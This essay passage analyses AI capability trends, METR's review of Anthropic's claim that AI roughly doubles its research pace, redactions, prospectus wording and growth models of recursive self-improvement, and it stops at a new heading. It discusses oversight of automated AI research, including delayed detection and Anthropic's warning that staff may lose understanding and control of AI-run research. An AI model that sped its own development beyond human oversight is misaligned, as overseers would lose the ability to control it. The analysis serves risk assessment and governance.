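METR's coverage is too patchy to give equally good slopes for all developers, but the ECI offers a rough substitute. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, Anthropic's gain of 18 points in the year to September 2026 amounts to a doubling every 3.3 months, and the gains of OpenAI and Google DeepMind amount to one about every five months. These figures have all the flaws of the index, and the conversion can be wrong by a whole doubling when we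 compare models from different companies, as it is for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

### What distorts the comparison

Release timing distorted Google DeepMind's slope the most. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) points out that the company had released no proprietary model above its smaller Flash class for more than seven months before Argon. Google DeepMind's score for September 2026 in the first table therefore comes from a Flash model, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's come from their largest public ones. Google DeepMind gained 11.3 points in the year to 1 September, but 20.2 in the year to 13 October, when it released Argon to the public. Its research can't have sped up that much in six weeks.

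Which model leads also depends on the skills measured. Lee found that when Astra led the overall index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, it scored 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. AI research involves a lot of software engineering, so the overall leader was not necessarily the most helpful model for AI research. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in November on a benchmark that includes tasks in recursive self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best overall result but did badly at software engineering.

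Revising a benchmark can change the ranking of models even if the models stay the same. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, revised its Intelligence Index several times in September. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 points to 61 under one version and by 57 to 55 four days later, and that the two tied at 53 three days after that. The company added new tests, dropped one that had become too easy, and raised the share of private test material from 20% to 45% to prevent models from benefiting from memorised answers. A difference between scores from before and after these revisions therefore reflects changes in the index as well as differences between the models.

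Private tests help because developers can tune their models to public ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far their models trail the best closed models. Steady tuning would raise a developer's level but not its slope, so the slope is misleading only if the amount of tuning changes over time.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI learns in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9% with a software layer that rival developers could not use and 62.7% with the standard one. The amount of computing a model uses on each question also matters. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi observes that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index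 only at its maximum effort setting and ties with its rivals one step lower.

A different weighting of tasks can also reverse the order at the top. The Vals benchmark weights finance, coding, legal and tax work by each sector's share of the American economy. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Argon scored 68.9% on it, Claude Opus 5.5 67.0% and Astra 63.1%. On the ECI, Argon was 3 points below the other two. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max (58.2%) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (55.0%) scored below all three on the Vals benchmark, which is consistent with the two groups in the ECI data. The evidence for a gap between those groups is much stronger than the evidence for any order within the leading one.

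### Models the public cannot see

Red lines for AI research concern what happens inside a company, where staff may already use models that outsiders cannot test. If a company always releases its models six months after it starts using them, its public scores are six months out of date, but its slope is correct. The slope becomes wrong only when the delay changes:

public slope = internal slope × (1 − change in delay ÷ length of the period)

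If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, the public sees nine months of progress in twelve, and the measured slope is 75% of the true one. If the delay shrinks by three months instead, the measured slope is 125% of the true one. To make steady progress look twice as fast for a whole year, a company would have to shorten its delay by twelve months.

A delay that long is unlikely for the current models. A developer can't finish a model before its knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest information in its training data. Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* gives Argon's cutoff as March 2026, so Google DeepMind had the finished model for at most about six months before giving it to partners. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Fable 5.2's cutoff as June, which leaves at most about five months. Changes in the delay can therefore explain a doubling that lasts one quarter, but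 not one that lasts a year. However, these cutoffs provide no information about stronger models that a company never releases.

Anthropic's record shows how much a delay in general release can shift the date when a jump appears in public scores. According to Second Thoughts, Anthropic's engineers could use Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity work. Epoch AI's September table of general scores omits the model. The table shows Anthropic's best score rising by 4.8 points in the 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, although Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months earlier.

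OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science, so public scores don't show what that model could do. In November the company published how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI also asked other developers to publish their figures and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Such figures would show how fast a company's models were improving, even before it released them. They would be poor for comparing models from different companies, because perplexity depends on the text used for the test, and they would miss gains from training after pretraining.

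Google DeepMind planned to give its own teams a version of Argon without the restrictions on cybersecurity work. That makes the internal model less restricted than the public one, but not more capable at research. Little is public about unreleased models at xAI, Meta or the Chinese developers. The Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, so their internal models may be less far ahead of their public ones than the American companies' are. If so, the true US–China gap is larger than the gap in public scores, which would fit Amodei's higher estimate. But he gave only a general range, and he runs one of the competing companies.

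A deliberate delay will make Anthropic's next scores harder to interpret. Mathur reports that the company has moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. The delay is at least six weeks. Six weeks of progress is 1.6 points at the frontier's long-run pace and about 3 points at the pace from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. If Anthropic's scores rise more slowly in 2027, the cause might therefore be this decision rather than slower research.

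### What the companies say about their direction

The companies' statements about automated research don't match the order of their scores. Musk gave the earliest date, saying in March 2026 that xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of the year, "but not later" than 2027, according to the Associated Press explainer in the Los Angeles Times. Yet xAI had the lowest one-year slope of the eight developers, and its August model was seven months behind the trend.

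OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Latent Space reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the model as the automated research intern he had wanted. The company says it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that whether to proceed must depend on human control and informed democratic choices. The date is therefore a target for a capability and does not commit OpenAI to letting the system run unsupervised.

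By Anthropic's measurement, Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Anthropic encouraged competitors to publish similar figures. Without one from OpenAI, nobody can compare this share with progress there.

Around the end of November, Amodei said that AI could not yet build successive generations of models without human intervention but might be able to soon. He called it dangerous to allow this without oversight. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research would be exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is longer than the median stay at the top of the ECI, so a developer could lose the lead before its best model had contributed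 to the next one.

Microsoft describes a different goal. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, wants "humanist superintelligence" that works within limits and without a high degree of autonomy. The explainer gives no target date for Google, so Google DeepMind's plans for automating research are much less well documented than its place on the frontier trend in October.

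## How Anthropic came to say it had crossed its line

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. In November it told prospective shareholders that it had met its AI research threshold. Its models improved a great deal in those nine months, but the company also changed what it was judging, from mainly whether a model could do research without people to how fast the whole company was moving and would soon move.

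### The February report and METR's review

Anthropic's February risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models. Much of the evidence was unpublished. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this evidence included Anthropic's own tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and an internal survey on how people used the model.

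In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these.

METR also found that Anthropic's argument had a gap because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. For example, a model that cannot run a project may still double the pace of the people who do. METR later concluded that Anthropic's pace of research had begun to rise in October 2025, four months before the February report.

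METR still accepted the report's conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by May it also had results from its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. This was good evidence about Opus 4.6 but little help with the next model, because it came from three months of experience after release. METR therefore recommended using indicators that change earlier and running a larger survey.

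### "By less than a factor of 2"

In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier models, and the company had to explain the steeper trend. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the explanation in *Claude Mythos #3*. Anthropic interviewed the people who had made the gains, and they confirmed that they had done so without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company considered this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details were sensitive. The interviews covered only the work that had produced Mythos Preview. Any effect of the model on later research would take months to appear.

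By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the analysis. Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's progress may not have doubled, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If progress rises with the square root of researchers' output when computing power is fixed, doubling their output makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires four times the output.

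In its next risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company was noticeably less confident than before in its conclusion about automated research because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily alongside Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

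The report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. At that pace, a year's progress is only 11 days short of two years' progress at the old pace. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last day the report covered, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

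METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's statement was accurate but hid what outsiders most needed to know, which was how close the company was to its line. METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the period it covered. The correction could have come sooner if someone had required an outside review before the report was published. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, had the power to request such a review and did not.

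Anthropic's published estimates varied over the autumn. On 1 September, in the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic still favoured a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Thezvi recalls that by late September, in the Opus 5.5 card, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The figure in the Haiku 5.5 card was about 1.7. METR's figure in November was 1.9, and Infobae reports that it was higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

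The first autumn figure was a lower limit, and the estimates used different models and methods, so they don't show that the pace fell after July and then recovered. But the estimates differ by as much as half the original pace, far more than the gap between 1.97 and the threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining and reinforcement learning (training by reward), the computing power used in each area, and the test results of internal models. Anthropic also shared its analyses of how much AI was speeding up research, forecasts of a future model's results, and interviews with staff. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch) includes a German translation of METR's report.

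METR would have found a large acceleration surprising because new ideas tend to become harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. A developer that wants to go faster would therefore probably need much more of something else. Most of the METR staff on the project now accept the estimate of a twofold acceleration (range 1.3 to 3) for well-defined tasks, although the team had some disagreements. The estimate compares Anthropic's present pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

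The published part of the case depends on the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's AECI scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

Three unreleased models contributed to this result. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, writes in an essay on the findings that all three outperform every publicly available model. She adds that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out, and that almost every version still gave a roughly twofold speed-up. These checks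 make it unlikely that one analytical choice produced the result, but they cannot show whether benchmarks measure the right kind of progress.

#### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic trains its models with more computing power than it used to, but that power was also growing during the baseline period, so it would have had to grow faster to make the trend steeper. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

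METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. Some of the supporting evidence is public. In interviews and surveys, staff described gains that METR thought suggested the pace had doubled. One researcher said the team had found promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The timing also fits, since the trend steepened around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

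In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these figures as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led under 1% of the company's model research in February 2026 and 26% in August (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). The faster trend began in October 2025, so Claude cannot have caused it by leading research. Claude could still have helped as an assistant, which is how METR's interviewees said it mostly speeds up their work. AI now takes part in more than 90% of the research. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played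 a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. The 80% figure therefore applies to October 2026, not to the whole year before it.

#### The search for bottlenecks

If AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI, the pace should keep rising until something limits it. METR looked for limits in algorithmic progress, data, and computing power for training and experiments. It found no significant evidence that any of them would stop further progress within 12 months. Rodriguez reports that METR also could not rule out a much faster pace within six months.

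METR lacks confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and might have changed again with another month of access. thezvi notes that outsiders cannot assess the analysis either, because Anthropic redacted it. This finding is the least certain part of the assessment, but it matters most for a forecast, because a doubled pace could level off or keep rising.

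#### What Anthropic redacted

Under the terms of the investigation, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, which they did. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR provided a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

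Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help rivals go faster, increasing the danger METR was investigating. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable for details of research methods but weaker for summary figures, such as the range of estimates that led METR to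 80%, because a competitor would learn little from them about how to go faster.

METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its conclusions were also less favourable to Anthropic's August report than the company's own account was. These are reasons to trust METR's judgement on the hidden evidence, but they do not make the calculation repeatable.

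### Objections to the twofold estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord offered the strongest criticism Rodriguez had seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord found a speed-up of only about 1.4.

A rough calculation supports Ord. A one-off gain the size of Mythos Preview's adds about 0.4 to a speed-up measured over one year. Subtracting that from METR's 1.9 leaves 1.5, which is close to his estimate.

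A forecaster projecting next year's pace should first subtract the gain if it will not recur, but someone measuring how much more capable Anthropic's models became in a year should leave it in. Anthropic's threshold involves both concerns, because it requires two years' progress in one year and a trend that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. If the baseline period also contained gains from larger training runs, removing such a gain from the recent period alone would make the speed-up look too small.

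METR's finding about computing power does not refute the objection, because a company's total computing power can grow at a steady rate even while the company puts an unusually large share of it into one model.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. This is a fair answer for readers who trust METR, but it cannot persuade those who want to see the evidence. On the public evidence alone, 1.4 and 1.9 are both defensible.

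#### Catching up with rivals

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. Ramez Naam had similarly argued in April, about Mythos Preview, that Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them without any acceleration in the field as a whole. Mowshowitz replied that a developer that stops underperforming has still broken its own trend, so people should expect more from its next models.

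A developer can gain by catching up only until it draws level with the leader. Catching up can therefore explain much of Anthropic's gain up to June 2026, when it took the lead on the public ECI, but not the 11.5 points it gained between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. However, that 11.5-point gain is based on only two models.

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check METR's result against public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but came away convinced. Because he expected to disagree with METR, he is less likely to have chosen his methods to produce agreement. But public scores come from many of the same kinds of test, so his check cannot rule out that the tests themselves are misleading.

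#### Tasks that are easy to grade

METR limits its conclusion to well-defined tasks and says it is less certain about broader ones. Rodriguez considers this the biggest caveat, because growth in scores may have sped up more than growth in useful ability.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark-based forecasts and real work is widening, using data from OpenAI and Google on how staff use AI in their daily work. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that models could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures. His evidence therefore gives reason to doubt that benchmark gains carry over fully to research, but it does not measure Anthropic's pace.

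METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. One reason it gives is that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Its example is mathematics, where test scores have not risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve some of the field's most famous open problems. Neither side has a measure of progress on messy research that covers both the baseline period and the past year, which they would need to measure a speed-up on such work.

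### How much of the speed-up counts

Even if METR's numbers are right, they do not show whether Anthropic has doubled its pace in the sense its policy requires. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's own recent past, but the policy uses two baselines that exclude significant help from AI.

With the old pace set at 1, the present pace is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI causes 80% of that increase, it contributes 0.72 and other factors contribute 0.18. AI alone would then have raised the old pace to about 1.7, which is less than a doubling.

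In this example, the pace that Anthropic would expect without AI is not 1 but 1.18, because the other improvements would have happened anyway. Anthropic is then moving 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6 times, as fast as it would without AI. For a measured speed-up S and an AI share p of the extra progress, the calculation is:

speed-up over the pace without AI = S / (1 + (1 − p)(S − 1))

The table applies the formula to several measured speed-ups, with AI causing 80% of the extra progress each time.

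| Measured speed-up | Pace without AI | Speed-up over the pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Ord) | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (METR, from AECI scores) | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 (top of METR's plausible range) | 1.40 | 2.1 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's measured pace would have to reach 2.67 times its old pace before AI could be said to have doubled the pace. That figure is within METR's plausible range but well above its best estimate.

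But METR took the interviews and surveys to suggest that AI doubles the pace of progress. If progress with AI is 1.9 times the old pace, it would be 0.95 times the old pace without AI. AI would then account for all of the acceleration and also offset a small slowdown, which could happen if research were getting harder. The effect of AI is therefore 1.6 by the 80% estimate and 2 by the interviews and surveys. Both figures are rough, and the threshold is at the top of the range between them.

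#### The choice of baseline

The policy's other baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic has sustained without significant help from AI, whereas METR used the average pace of its baseline period. The two could differ in either direction:

- Anthropic's staff were already using AI in 2024 and 2025. If it supplied just 5% of the company's progress then, the pace without AI was 0.95, and METR's 1.9 becomes exactly 2.
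- The fastest sustained pace may have been above the average. If it was 10% higher, METR's 1.9 falls to about 1.7.

Anthropic attributes the 2025 speed-up to factors other than AI, so the early part of the faster trend could qualify as the baseline if it lasted for three model generations. The company would then have to double an already high pace. In August, however, it also believed that AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued.

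The February version of the policy uses another baseline, the average pace of progress over 2018–2024. METR's baseline overlaps with that period for only ten months, and the oldest unreleased model in its data dates from 2022, so its scores could not show the average pace since 2018. Progress would probably reach double the older baseline more easily, since progress across the industry was much slower before reasoning models arrived.

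Small, reasonable changes in attribution or baseline therefore move the estimate above or below 2. The policy requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's 80% easily meets that part of the test. It is much less clear whether the company had already doubled its pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it seemed to have, while Anthropic relied on its expectations instead.

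### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was finishing its work. On 26 October it publicly filed its registration statement, which describes the company and its risks to investors, and it amended the statement on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. It filed a second amendment on 10 November. Zinner compared the passages on AI research in all three versions.

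In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, and deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

METR published its two reports on 5 November, between the amendments. The reports may have influenced the final wording, but Anthropic had already come close to a declaration three days earlier. The National Law Review notes that companies revise such filings for several reasons, including questions from the regulator, new business developments and management decisions. The dates alone are not enough to establish which applied here.

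A company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose a risk early, since investors may sue over one it left out, and a commercial reason to advertise fast progress. Neither incentive makes the determination wrong, but because of them, its appearance in a prospectus is not by itself strong evidence of a change inside the company.

On 9 November, Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. A day later, it determined that it had crossed the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall pace. This reasoning is consistent with its measured progress, which was slightly above or below the threshold depending on the baseline. Expecting any further acceleration could therefore be enough to put the company over.

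#### Why Anthropic recognised past acceleration late

Anthropic explained in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which change only after the thing they measure has changed. Researchers have to make faster progress, train a model that benefits from it, test the model, and then collect enough scores to tell a change in slope from noise.

Suppose a developer's pace of progress doubles on 1 October, and the first model to benefit finishes training at the start of January. With errors as large as those on Anthropic's recent scores, the doubling would take more than four further months to detect, so the developer could not be reasonably sure of it before May. By then, it would have made as much progress in seven months as it would have made in fourteen at the old pace.

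Anthropic took longer than that. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, but Anthropic did not publish its estimate of at least 1.5 until late September 2026, almost a year later. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because the scores fitted a single jump about as well as a faster trend. But the company also relied on interviews about finished work, which could not have revealed how its newest models were affecting its research.

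The amount of code that staff merge, the share of research that Claude leads and employees' estimates of their own productivity all rose sharply before the benchmark trend was clear. But nobody knows how to convert these indicators into a rate of progress. For example, staff reported 12-fold gains, while METR estimated that the company was moving about twice as fast.

The early signals may also become harder to interpret. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude takes on more of the work, the company may lose track of some of its research processes, and people may find them difficult to understand and control.

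A determination based on expectations avoids the delay, but it relies on forecasts that outsiders cannot examine. METR saw forecasts of a future model's results, and Anthropic redacted them. According to Zinner, the company has not disclosed which models it expects to meet the threshold, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Anthropic made the determination five days later, before publishing that analysis, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news and policy pages.

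## What makes progress steeper

A developer's rate of progress depends on how fast its inputs grow. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of the computing power used to train a model and how efficiently the developer's algorithms use it. Researchers call this product "effective compute".

Suppose computing power grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold, and each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of index points. If the developer triples the computing power of one training run, the index jumps ahead by about four months of progress, but its slope stays the same because effective compute still grows 24-fold a year afterward. Doubling the slope would require effective compute to grow 576-fold a year (24 × 24). For that, either computing power would have to grow 96-fold a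 year instead of fourfold, or efficiency 144-fold instead of sixfold, with the other growing as before.

### A larger training run

A single larger training run gives a jump in capability, which the developer keeps only if later models build on that run. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was unusually large for its time. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, chief science officer Jared Kaplan compares the pretraining loss of models, including GPT-4.5, with their AECI scores. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. The figures for OpenAI come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the paper.

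| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. But o3, released two months after GPT-4.5, had almost the same loss as GPT-4o, so OpenAI did not keep the gain from size in its next leading model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI was badly disappointed because GPT-4.5 seemed worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Anthropic, by contrast, kept the gain from Mythos Preview in its later Mythos models.

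A developer that keeps improving its pretraining from one model to the next makes steady progress instead of a single jump. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's own loss figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The loss has improved since GPT-5.3, with a large gain by GPT-6.2 and another in the next internal model. Better pretraining may therefore be a second source of OpenAI's steady progress in 2026, one it lacked in 2024 and 2025. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test the models on.

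### Faster growth of computing power

If computing power grows at a constant rate, however high, the existing trend already reflects that growth. The trend steepens only if the growth rate rises, and it flattens again when the rate falls back.

Revenue could pay for faster growth in training compute. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. If training compute grew in proportion to revenue, and efficiency grew sixfold a year throughout, progress would be about 1.3 times as steep in 2026 as in 2024. But companies also need chips, buildings and electricity, which take longer to obtain than revenue.

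Faster growth in training compute does not seem to explain Anthropic's recent pace. METR ruled it out as the cause, and Kaplan's paper reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. The role of the computing power that researchers use for experiments is in dispute.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) independently supports a large role for it, estimating that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and under 3 × 10^24 after two. If computing power grows fourfold a year, efficiency accounts for about 56% of the combined growth on a log scale.

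The trend line steepens only if discoveries come faster or get bigger. Efficiency that improves sixfold every year gives a straight line, even if it accounts for a large share of the slope, and one exceptional discovery gives a jump. Neither Kaplan's statement nor the sixfold average shows that discoveries are coming faster or getting bigger.

Kaplan also had a position to defend, since he was responding to OpenAI's proposal for a common limit on pretraining loss and wanted regulators to watch other measures. But his figures weaken the claim that rules on training compute are enough, a claim that would have suited a developer keen to avoid limits. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

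### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Epoch AI found that reasoning models gave the industry both a jump in capability and a faster rate of improvement. The table above shows both for OpenAI. From GPT-4o to o1, the AECI score rose by 15.5 points with no change in pretraining loss. From o1 to o3, four months apart, it rose by another 6.5 points, or about 20 points a year. Anthropic's scores also rose with almost no change in pretraining loss. Between June 2024 and February 2025, they went from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 133 for 3.6 and 140 for 3.7, or about 15 points a year.

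A new training method can have this double effect because developers start by using little computing power on it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Progress then has to slow unless the method becomes more efficient or computing budgets grow much faster.

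Toby Ord predicted a slowdown of this kind in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every word it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may work for hours before it learns whether its answer was right. Ord calculated that a model therefore learns between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than in pretraining. The slowdown had not appeared in the ECI by November 2026, when the frontier was above the old trend line. Other improvements may have more than made up for the inefficiency so far, or the amount of information may matter less than what the information is about.

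### The feedback loop

AI labour differs from the other drivers because better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI. Economists describe research with a growth equation that fits this case:

growth rate of A = c × R ÷ A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research input (the combined effect of people, AI and experiments) and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 0.5, a developer whose efficiency has risen fourfold needs twice its original research input to keep improving at the same rate. Companies have had to add researchers and computing power every year to keep that rate steady.

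A one-off increase in research input (R) speeds up progress only temporarily. If AI doubles R once, efficiency at first grows twice as fast, but researchers then use up ideas sooner, and the growth rate drifts back toward its earlier path. On a chart, this looks like a jump spread over months or years. The slope stays steeper only if AI's help keeps growing.

With the loop added, research input rises with efficiency as A^γ, where γ measures how strongly better AI raises research input. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(γ − β). Progress keeps accelerating if the ratio r = γ ÷ β is above 1, stays steady if it equals 1, and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

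| γ | r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 21 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last in the bottom row and 15% more in the top row. The first two doublings take nearly the same time across the rows, so early data are a poor guide to which row a developer is in.

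#### Estimates of r

A period of steady progress gives an estimate of β, because research input must have grown just fast enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. If efficiency grew sixfold a year while research input doubled, β is log 2 ÷ log 6, or 0.39. If research input tripled instead, β is 0.61.

One estimate of γ comes from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI does nearly all the labour, its labour grows in proportion to A, and research compute stays fixed, then γ is 0.55. That makes r about 1.4 with the lower value of β and 0.9 with the higher one. Whether the loop sustains itself would therefore depend on whether research input doubled or tripled each year, and outsiders can't tell which because companies don't publish that figure.

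Published estimates also fall on both sides of the critical value. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, put r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range is wide because nobody has run AI research with AI doing most of the work, and estimates from other kinds of software or earlier years may not apply.

#### Experiments as a bottleneck

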